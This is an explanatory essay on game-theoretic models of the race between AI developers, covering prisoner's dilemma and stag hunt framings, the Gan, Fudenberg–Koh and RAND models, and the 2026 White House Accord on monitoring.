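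Pham and colleagues also ran small trials with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither became steadily less safe as the group grew. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these trials can't resolve the theoretical models' conflicting results on the number of competitors.

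## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Before two developers decide how much safety to give up, each faces a simpler choice between building the system now and holding back. Suppose each chooses without knowing what the other will do. The running example already gives a value to each of the four possible results. In the table, *s* is the chance that a system is safe, whichever developer builds it.

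| Result for the developer | Formula | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds and the rival holds back | *a* · *s* | 80 | 65 |
| Both hold back | *n* | 70 | 70 |
| Both build | ½ · (*a* + *b*) · *s* | 56 | 45.5 |
| It holds back and the rival builds | *b* · *s* | 32 | 26 |

At a safety level of 0.8, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 80 instead of 70 if the rival holds back, and 56 instead of 32 if the rival builds. So both developers build and get 56 each, although they would get 70 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other but would both do better if both stayed silent.

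At 0.65, the developer's best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival builds, the developer should still build, because 45.5 is more than 26. But if the rival holds back, the developer should hold back too, because a system this risky is worth only 65 and waiting is worth 70. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, one in which both developers hold back and one in which both build, and both prefer the first.

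Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters for agreements to hold back. Each side gains by breaking such an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt neither side gains by breaking it as long as it expects the other to keep it.

### Where the game changes

The game switches where building alone is worth exactly as much as both holding back, which is where *a* · *s* = *n*, or

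*s* = *n*/*a*

In the example this threshold is 0.7. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma above it and a stag hunt below it. The rival's safe win, *b*, does not appear in the formula, so the threshold doesn't depend on how much the developers dislike losing to each other. That dislike does affect how much a developer loses if it holds back and the rival doesn't.

The formula also requires winning to be worth more than losing (*a* > *b*), since otherwise a developer would be happy to let the rival build. And both developers holding back must be worth more than both building. If *n* were only 50, then at a safety level of 0.8 the developers would get 56 if both built and 50 if both held back. Game theorists call this deadlock, and the developers would have no reason to agree to hold back.

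Escaping a prisoner's dilemma is good for the players but may not be good for the world. In the running example, the developers would agree to wait at a safety level *s* of 0.8, although the world does better if they race. But for a more patient world, with *N* = 90, somebody should build only if *s* is above 0.9. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the developers would then be stuck in a race even though waiting would be better for both them and the world.

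### Disaster nine times as bad as victory is good

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, finds the same switch from a different starting point. It argues against the view that a country or company must build because its rivals will, which it quotes as "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button".

The post separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Suppose a country loses 1 point by building, and the only country with the weapons can take 2 points from its rival. Each country then does better by building, whether or not the other builds, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that both already have the weapons. If neither strikes, both get 0. If only one strikes, it suffers retaliation and gets −2, while the other gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Each country wants to strike only if it expects the other to, which is a stag hunt.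 The post says the AI race can resemble the second case more than the first.

It sets the value of nobody building at 0 and measures how good winning is and how bad disaster is from there. The game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of disaster exceeds

(how good winning is) ÷ (how good winning is + how bad disaster is)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk has to be above 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the risk only has to be above 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 1 percent. In the running example, a safe win is 30 points better than waiting and a disaster is 70 points worse, so the threshold is a risk of 30 percent, or a safety level of 0.7. People disagree a great deal about both the right ratio and the risk.

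Some of the post's simplifying assumptions matter much more than others. One is that losing is as bad as winning is good, which holds in the running example because the rival's safe win is 30 points worse than waiting. If losing were less bad, with *b* at 60, the switch would stay at 0.7, but both developers would prefer racing to waiting above a safety level of 0.875. The post also gives each side an even chance of winning. If one developer had a 90 percent chance, the switch would still be at 0.7, but a race at a safety level of 0.8 would be worth 75.2 to that developer, so it would reject a mutual halt that its rival would welcome.

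Different beliefs about safety are a bigger obstacle to agreement, because one confident developer is enough to start a race. Suppose one developer gives its own system a 0.8 chance of being safe, the other gives its own 0.65, and each accepts the other's figure. The first builds whatever the second does, because 80 is more than 70. The second would hold back if the first did, but because the first will build, the second does better by building too (48.5 instead of 32).

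The assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster has the opposite effect. If both systems are eventually used and either can ruin everything, the outcome when both developers build is worth 70 · *s*² in the example. Holding back alone is still worth 40 · *s*, which is more when *s* is below about 0.57. A developer should then hold back even if it is sure its rival will build, because a second dangerous system would only add to the risk. The post's author makes the same point in the discussion below the post and calls this a harmony game.

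### How sure a developer has to be

Even in a stag hunt, holding back pays only for a developer that is confident enough in its rival. Askell and colleagues give a general rule. They describe a table in which two companies each either cooperate, meaning that they develop responsibly, or defect, and each company has its own value for each of the four results. Let *R* be its value for both cooperating, *T* for defecting alone, *P* for both defecting and *S* for cooperating alone, and let *q* be the probability it gives to the other's cooperation. It should cooperate if

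*q* · *R* + (1 − *q*) · *S* > *q* · *T* + (1 − *q*) · *P*

In a stag hunt this puts a minimum on *q*:

*q* > (*P* − *S*) ÷ ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*))

*P* − *S* is what a developer loses by cooperating with a rival that defects. *R* − *T* is what it gains by cooperating with a rival that cooperates, instead of cheating it. At a safety level of 0.65 these are 19.5 and 5, so a developer should cooperate only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the rival will too. At 0.6 it needs to be 64 percent sure, and at 0.5 only 43 percent.

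This qualifies the post's most striking figure, that a stag hunt begins at a risk of 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. An agreement at that threshold would be extremely fragile, because each side would have to be certain that the other would cooperate. With the post's payoffs, the necessary confidence falls to 63 percent at a risk of 15 percent and to 44 percent at a risk of 20 percent.

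Askell and colleagues use their rule to pick out five factors that favour cooperation. The last column below shows how sure a developer in the running example would have to be, at a safety level of 0.65, if the factor improved by five points.

| Factor | What improves | Confidence needed (80% before) |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer is surer that the rival will hold back | 80% |
| Shared upside | Both holding back is worth more | 66% |
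| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 74% |
| Low advantage | Building alone is worth less | 66% |
| Shared downside | Both building is worth less | 74% |

More trust doesn't change how sure the developer must be that its rival will hold back, but it makes the developer more likely to be that sure. Among the payoffs, shared upside and low advantage help most here, because a developer that already needs to be 80 percent sure of its rival is mostly weighing what happens if the rival does hold back.

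In the prisoner's dilemma at 0.8, trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains 10 points by building. Someone has to remove that gain by making mutual restraint more valuable or building alone less valuable. This is why Askell and colleagues regard a stag hunt as the easier problem. Every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

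Familiar institutions affect the same factors. Fines and liability make defecting less attractive, and customers who pay more for safe products make cooperating more attractive. A very close race makes defecting more tempting, so each company has less reason to trust the others. A company that underestimates the risk is more likely to defect, and more cautious companies that see this have less reason to trust it.

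### When holding back means going slower

In the running example, holding back means nobody builds the system yet. Several models that seem to be about the same choice instead compare a fast race with a slower one.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, models a race between two countries, exactly one of which will build AGI. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, *c*, from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

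Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*, but brings on the shared cost. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(½ − *x*) · (first prize − second prize) > *c*

and otherwise a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. If the first prize is worth 100, the second 40, and *x* is 0.2, the switch comes at a shared cost of 18.

In the model, both countries bear the full cost if either accelerates, even if the slower one wins. A country whose rival is accelerating therefore loses nothing by accelerating too, however large the cost. If the cost arose only when an accelerated system finished first, a slow country could avoid it by winning. With the same numbers, the game would then be a prisoner's dilemma for costs below 22.5 and a stag hunt for costs between 22.5 and 90. Above 90, each country would stay slow even if the other accelerated.

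Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, with some income in each round. This income can make restraint harder. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country that accelerates alone earns one point more per round than it would if both were slow. If both countries commit to a pace at the start, a slow pace is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 27, instead of 18. AI companies sell their models long before anyone reaches AGI, so this version is probably closer to their situation than the single-choice game.

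Threats of retaliation can help keep both countries to the slower pace. Suppose each country stays slow until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. Suppose also that the shared loss is 10, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. Each country earns 3 points a round if both are slow and 2 if both accelerate, while a lone accelerator earns 4. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, keeping the agreement beats cheating by about 15 points. If the chance is 80 percent, cheating comes out ahead by about 4.5 points, because there will probably be no later rounds in which to punish it. Askell and colleagues suspect that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played only once.

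A later RAND paper by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds existential risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues, whose model of two states appeared earlier, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. A state that "pauses" in this model still builds, but more slowly and with complete safety. If both developers in the running example paused in this way, each would expect 70 points, which happens to be what it would get if nobody built. But the world would get 100 instead of 70, because it would end up with a safe system. The model therefore supports a slower, safer race, but provides little evidence about a ban on building.

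The results depend on the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning, the cost of disaster compared with the benefit of victory, and what the paper calls technological uncertainty. The paper bases its 15 percent risk from racing on surveys of researchers. Each state has two thresholds for the cost of disaster, one for pausing alongside the other state and one for pausing while the other races.

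Combining the thresholds gives four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, either both pause or both race, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest at the paper's lower level of uncertainty. Each number is the ratio of the harm from disaster to the benefit of victory.

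| Chances of winning at the same pace | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 70% and 30% | below 2.6 | 2.6 to 4.9 | none | above 4.9 |
| 90% and 10% | below 1.0 | none | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

Trust matters most when the states are evenly matched. If one is far ahead, it can pause whatever the other does, and the outcome depends on whether the weaker state races. Racing while the leader pauses raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. The weaker state chooses not to race once disaster is about 3.7 times as bad as victory is good.

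A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of victory, the two thresholds for evenly matched states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More technological uncertainty also lowers them, to 0.8 and 2.2 at the paper's higher level, because racing then improves a state's chance of winning by less. Roussel and colleagues attribute this effect to neither state being sure that superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins, so the uncertainty is about which one.

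Raising the assumed risk of racing above 15 percent makes an agreement to pause more attractive, but it also makes it much worse to be the only state that keeps it, because in this model a state that takes more risk also moves faster. If racing carried a 30 percent risk, evenly matched states would pause together once disaster was only 0.6 times as bad as victory is good, but a state would pause alone only if disaster were about 21 times as bad.

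Roussel and colleagues think there is currently little room for a stable moratorium but that the room is growing. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. This is good evidence of concern, but not of how a government would weigh a disaster against losing to a rival.

### Racing against one's own interest

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions whether speed is in a developer's selfish interest at all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) pictures cities that each haul a wooden horse through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get one first, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. She thinks the difference between racing and having good reason to race matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals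 to slow down.

Her 2023 article in TIME explains that one side can at least win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. Whether rushing is then a mistake depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, how much the danger rises when another developer speeds up, and how rivals respond.

In the running example, a selfish developer should hold back if its rival will, provided that *s* is below 0.7. The stronger claim, that it should hold back even while the rival builds, requires that its own system add to the danger, as in the version where either system can ruin everything and *s* is below about 0.57. Grace allows for this possibility but does not establish that we are in it.

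If we knew that racing to build AI would do us no good, slowing down would take much less diplomacy than people expect. Grace (2022) observes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that nearly everyone avoids eating sand, without a treaty, because they know it would do them no good. Valuable technologies can also progress slowly. She points out that countries barely pursue genetic modification of people, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it.

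*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state that cares about survival has a strong reason to win the race, but its rivals have an equally strong reason to stop it. Suppose the developer in the running example were a state, and building carried a 0.2 chance of provoking a war as bad as an AI disaster. Building a system with a 0.8 chance of being safe would then have a 0.64 chance of ending well. Building alone would be worth 64, which is less than waiting, so the game would be a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

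Tan seems to contradict all this by finding that a worse disaster does not slow the race, because both players suffer it either way. He contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits can expect to survive, so the prospect of a worse war makes it less willing to strike.

But Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the player does not. He says that the RAND model describes the choice before a race, and his describes a race already under way. His payoffs can also be used to answer the earlier question. The table uses his model with the same figures as before: a deployment cost of 10, a 0.8 chance of safety and a loss of 100 to each player in a disaster. Each player gets 0 if neither deploys, and if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

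| Value of the prize | Deploys alone | Both try | Rival deploys alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −21.2 | −20.6 | −20 | Harmony: hold back regardless |
| 20 | −14 | −17 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 45 | 6 | −7 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70 | 26 | 3 | −20 | Deadlock: both prefer to race |

The game changes at prizes of 12.5, 37.5 and 62.5, which are Tan's three deployment thresholds. His "suicide region", between 12.5 and 37.5, is a stag hunt throughout. As he says, players who expect each other to deploy will race to an outcome that is bad for both, but they have no reason to deploy if they expect each other to wait. His scepticism about voluntary pauses fits the range from 37.5 to 62.5 much better, because in that range each player gains by breaking a pause.

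The same applies to his claim that a warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race. If an accident convinced both players that they would lose 150 in a disaster instead of 100, each would still deploy at 12.5 if it expected the other to. But with a prize of 45, they would now be in a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, so they could keep an agreement that neither would have kept before the accident.

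A greater fear of disaster makes a player more willing to deploy if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Tan calls this the saviour premium. If the player gives itself a 0.8 chance of safety and its rival 0.7, and counts a disaster as a loss of 50, it deploys once the prize is worth 6.25 instead of 12.5. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 100, it deploys however small the prize is. Both players can believe their own system is the safer one, in which case a greater fear of disaster makes both race harder.

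### Trust and verification

Even if the race is a stag hunt, two developers who suspect each other will both build, and each will be right to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts this. It argues that a treaty would, strictly speaking, need no enforcement, because neither side would want to break it, and that the hard part would be assuring each side that the other was complying. The opponent it quotes thinks compliance would be nearly impossible to enforce.

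Inspection can change the payoffs as well as reassure each developer. Suppose inspectors catch a secret project three times in four, early enough for the other developer to restart and make the race even again. At a safety level of 0.65, cheating is then worth about 50 instead of 65, and holding back while the rival cheats is worth about 41 instead of 26. Holding back becomes the better choice once a developer is 20 percent sure that its rival will do the same, compared with 80 percent without inspection.

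At 0.8, the same inspectors turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If its rival keeps the agreement, a developer gets 62 on average from cheating and 70 from keeping it too. Keeping it is the better choice if the developer is at least 43 percent sure that its rival will do the same. Catching just over two in five secret projects would be enough to remove the advantage of cheating. These figures assume that inspectors catch the projects early. Cheating is more attractive if a secret project has already built up a lead by the time they find it.

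In every version of Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation requires verification, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. In the repeated version, countries also need verification to detect cheating before they can punish it. Askell and colleagues add that trust tends to reinforce itself, as does suspicion. A company that is open about its work gives others a reason to trust it, and their trust gives it more reason to cooperate. It may also be unclear what counts as cheating. Companies can spend too little on safety without meaning to, and rivals can mistake an honest disagreement about testing for a breach.

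Tan expects monitoring to work well early in a race, when a developer can see that its rivals are years from finishing and so has no reason to rush. He expects it to work badly near the end, when a developer that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system at once to avoid losing everything. He therefore wants to combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. With the figures above, a 40 percent share would raise the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, and an equal split would remove any advantage in deploying first.

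## How much faster rivals go than they would jointly choose

In the running example, two developers who keep cutting safety end up with about 46.7 points each, but they would get 70 each if both held back. Some economists have tried to express the same gap as how many months sooner competing laboratories finish than they would if they chose one pace together, and how much risk the hurry adds.

### Three laboratories and a takeoff period

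Gan's model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI systems can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories has a stock of computing power that doubles every six months. The laboratory divides it among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5 percent. Each laboratory decides once, for the whole period, how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

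Quadrupling the compute for capability research only doubles the pace of progress. Because compute keeps growing, a laboratory that cuts the share it uses for this research from 50 to 25 percent finishes in 22 months instead of 18. Better models also speed up research, so a laboratory at full speed needs 15 months for the first half of the progress and 3 for the second.

Keeping a model of a given capability in use adds some risk every month, and training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds risk with each step up. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each level better prepared, but it also spends longer there. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure, and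 in Gan's calibration nobody would have a reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys them all. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win the prize.

### Why each laboratory hurries

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. A rate of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 percent, which corresponds to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. "The value of a month" is his term for how much cumulative hazard falls when all the laboratories take one more month. At the racing pace, that value is about 8.25 percent.

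Now suppose that one laboratory considers taking a month longer by itself. Its own research accounts for a third of the danger, so cumulative hazard falls by only 2.75 percent. The delay costs the laboratory 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because money is worth less later, and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. The gain and the cost are equal, so it stays at the racing pace. In general, laboratories stop slowing down when

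value of a month = *k* · *r* + *κ* · (*k* − 1) · *π*

Here *k* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With *k* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 7.5 percent and *π* = 0.5, the right side is 8.25 percent.

If the three rivals choose one pace together, a month's delay brings the full reduction in hazard. It doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, because all three arrive later. They lose only the 0.25 percent from discounting, so they keep slowing down until the reduction in hazard from another month is worth no more than that.

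The table shows what happens when one or both reasons to hurry disappear. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Value of a month at which laboratories stop slowing | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
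| Race in which speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A research share of 0.06 percent does not halt capability research, because compute grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. By the end, the laboratories use more than three times as much compute for capability research as a racing laboratory uses at the start. That growth requires someone to keep doubling the supply of chips for almost six years while the laboratories use nearly all of them to serve customers. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, so a slower race in his model never discourages investors.

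A more modest rule that lets the laboratories delay by at most 12 months also helps. At the best common pace under that rule, development takes 30 months and has a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### How much the contest contributes

Gan attributes most of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize, but the exact share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory first starts counting all the hazard it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

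The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in it to offset any private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Either force alone would support a research share of only a few percent.

Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest explains 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, or 44 percent on average. At this lower level of danger, the harm that each laboratory ignores explains slightly more of the gap than the prize does.

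### One careful laboratory, a fourth competitor, or no secrets

If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals slow down a little, from 50 percent research to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only about 27 percent of the reduction that the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. But Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals respond to restraint by slowing only if the prize is large enough compared with a laboratory's ordinary business. It must be more than three times as large with three laboratories, and more than eight times as large with four. In his starting values, the prize is exactly three times as large.

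The number of competitors has a larger effect. Two laboratories would use 11 percent of their compute for capability research, take about 28 months and run a 53 percent risk. Four would each use 95 percent, the model's maximum, and finish in under 15 months with an 81 percent risk. So a merger that left two laboratories instead of three would reduce the risk more than complete restraint by one laboratory would.

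These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, laboratories may slow down as others join, because each has a smaller chance of winning. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five laboratories.

In Gan's model, publishing all capability research immediately reduces research as much as a common rule would. It ends the contest and also makes each laboratory take the whole hazard into account, because its findings speed up every laboratory's progress and raise the danger they all share. Ending the contest alone leaves research at 0.33 percent, while full publication lowers it to 0.06 percent. But real laboratories keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. The model leaves those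 rivals out.

### What the 18 months can and cannot tell us

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from the behaviour of competing companies. He then chose *κ* so that his laboratories would race at that speed. We can therefore use the model to work out how strongly the market must reward an early arrival if laboratories do race that fast, and how far they would slow down under other arrangements. The model is not evidence that they will finish in 18 months.

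No reward for speed can make laboratories settle on 50 percent research if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then packed into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more danger and delay is less worthwhile. If *κ* keeps its original value, the laboratories race even faster, reaching the 95 percent limit for periods of 9 or 12 months. The calibration also fails if safety research is much less productive than assumed, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having models in use rather than from training new ones.

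The most awkward limit is that Gan's breakdown of the gap no longer works if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Discounting and the uncounted hazard are then enough to push laboratories past 50 percent research without any contest. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. His own figure should be higher, because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed with little safety work, but many researchers might still accept a figure below 11.8 percent.

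The 69 months are also the best common pace only for the laboratories' joint interest, which may differ from the world's.

### When success itself is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that in a crowded enough race, companies keep going even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the running example, this happens with only two developers once they have cut their safety levels to about 0.67, because winning is then worth 67 to the winner, compared with 70 if nobody builds.

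In the economists' model, when the same resources are split among more companies, the companies together devote more of them to speed, and the first system built is more likely to be unsafe. In Gan's model, each additional laboratory brings its own compute, so the two models lead to similar conclusions about competition from different assumptions.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes the first AGI safer if reaching AGI still has a positive expected value, but more dangerous if there are so many companies that the expected value is no longer positive. A regulator would therefore need to know which case applies before limiting companies' compute.

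These economists are more hopeful than Gan about the effect of one company's restraint. According to UChicago Harris, they find that if a company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is difficult to make convincing when the company could reverse it in private.

### Firms that watch each other

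Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses its pace once and cannot react to what the others do. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop that restriction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their two firms can see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment, anywhere between a complete pause and a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents how far safety research and society's preparations have advanced, rises at a steady rate below the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

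The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by moving up with the threshold. Which they do depends on how dangerous it is to be above it. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, *β* the rate at which the rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of the threshold as a share of full speed. For a constant danger above the threshold, the two critical rates of disaster are

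(1 − *g*) · (*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*) · *α*

If the rate of disaster is lower than the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing, both firms are better off racing. No agreement to pace can then last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by going at full speed. If the rate of disaster is higher than the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone, a firm in the lead gains by keeping to the threshold for a while even when its rival never slows, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

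Between the two rates, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm races if it expects the other to race and paces if it expects the other to pace, much as in a stag hunt.

One of the paper's numerical examples has *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5. If the unit of time is a year, a firm's full-speed progress over a year multiplies its profits by about 7.4, and its rival's divides them by about 2.7. The critical rates are then 0.5 and 1, which correspond to a 39 percent and a 63 percent chance of disaster in a year. Both are enormous, yet two firms that care only about profit would jointly prefer to run any risk up to the first. Firms hold back at lower risks when progress affects profits less. If profits respond a tenth as strongly, the critical chances drop to about 5 and 10 percent a year.

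Gan's 75 percent risk, averaged over 18 months, is a rate of about 0.92 a year. That is between the two critical rates in this example, so firms that could watch each other might manage to pace themselves. His 25 percent risk averages only 0.19 a year, and at that rate they would race. The comparison is rough because most of the danger in his model comes in the last three months.

Faster safety research lowers both critical rates. If the threshold rises at 90 percent of full speed, they are 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then gains little over pacing. But a late start can undo this effect. If safety is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up means a long period of danger without growth, so the leading firm prefers to keep going.

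Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that breaks the agreement keeps the lead it builds before its rival notices. With a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the paper's formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing only if new models stay hidden for less than about seven months before deployment. At a rate of 0.6, the limit is about one month. Above the higher critical rate, firms can sustain pacing however long models stay hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within a company, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting progress before deployment.

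### Could the private and the best speed be close?

Some people accept that competition speeds AI up but doubt that the effect is large. The people who run AI companies would lose their fortunes and perhaps their lives in a catastrophe, so they already have strong reasons to be careful. Governments slow development with export controls, tariffs and regulation, and officials have an incentive to slow it too much, because they get the credit for a restriction while people everywhere bear the losses. Even without rivalry, people would be eager for the wealth and medical progress that AI could bring. On this view, those who want a slower pace mostly have different beliefs about the risk or different values, and the race has only a small effect on the pace.

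The first of these reasons finds little support in the models. In Gan's model, every laboratory loses everything it has at stake if there is a catastrophe, yet they still race. Even if each laboratory counted the full danger of its own research, competition would keep the risk at 33 percent, far above the 5.8 percent under the common rule.

Government measures to slow AI development could in principle have the same effect as a common rule, but they would have to be very strong. If a year's delay worked like a common limit on research, it would close about two-fifths of Gan's gap. A forecast of 18 months presumably also accounts for existing measures.

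Competition itself sometimes slows companies down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profits. First-mover advantages can make competitors deploy too early, and the risk of this grows as their technologies become more alike. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience at no cost to itself, in which case too few firms deploy. If this second effect dominated, competitors would go slower than they would jointly choose. The present race looks more like the case where firms deploy too early, since the leading developers are a few months apart and release models frequently.

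The view is much stronger if the risk is low. By Gan's equations, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 5 percent and the reward for speed stayed the same, racing laboratories would finish in about 15 months with a 6 percent risk. Under a common rule they would take about 22 months, with a risk of about 4 percent. The gap in time would shrink from 51 months to about 8. Whether private and joint speeds are close therefore depends mainly on the size of the risk, and to that extent the sceptics are right that the dispute is about facts. Finishing eight months sooner may still not justify adding two percentage points to the whole world's risk of catastrophe.

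The sceptics can also object to the benchmark, since the laboratories' joint payoff leaves out what everybody else gains from having AI sooner. But for the 18-month race to be the best pace for the world, the world would have to lose 8.25 percent of everything at stake with each month of delay, or about 63 percent over a year. In the 25 percent case, the required loss is about 1.7 percent a month, or 18 percent over a year. It is hard to see a year's delay causing a loss that large, because people already have most of what they would lose in a catastrophe and would keep it while they waited.

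Another test of whether developers would prefer everyone to go slower is whether they lobby for rules that slow everyone, while going as fast as they can until such rules exist. For years there was little visible lobbying of this kind, which supported the sceptics, but the evidence now counts against them. Besides the laboratory heads who backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites, urging the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require.

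This evidence has another possible explanation. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies' profits. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says companies may want common rules out of self-interest, because the rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A rule that slowed the leaders would be better evidence of a shared wish for restraint than one that mainly kept newcomers out.

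### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, has four layers:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company has to make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
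- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the whole arrangement.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord is voluntary for now, but its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length.

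The accord does not slow the race in Gan's model, and turning the four layers into law would not slow it either, because each company would still choose its own speed.

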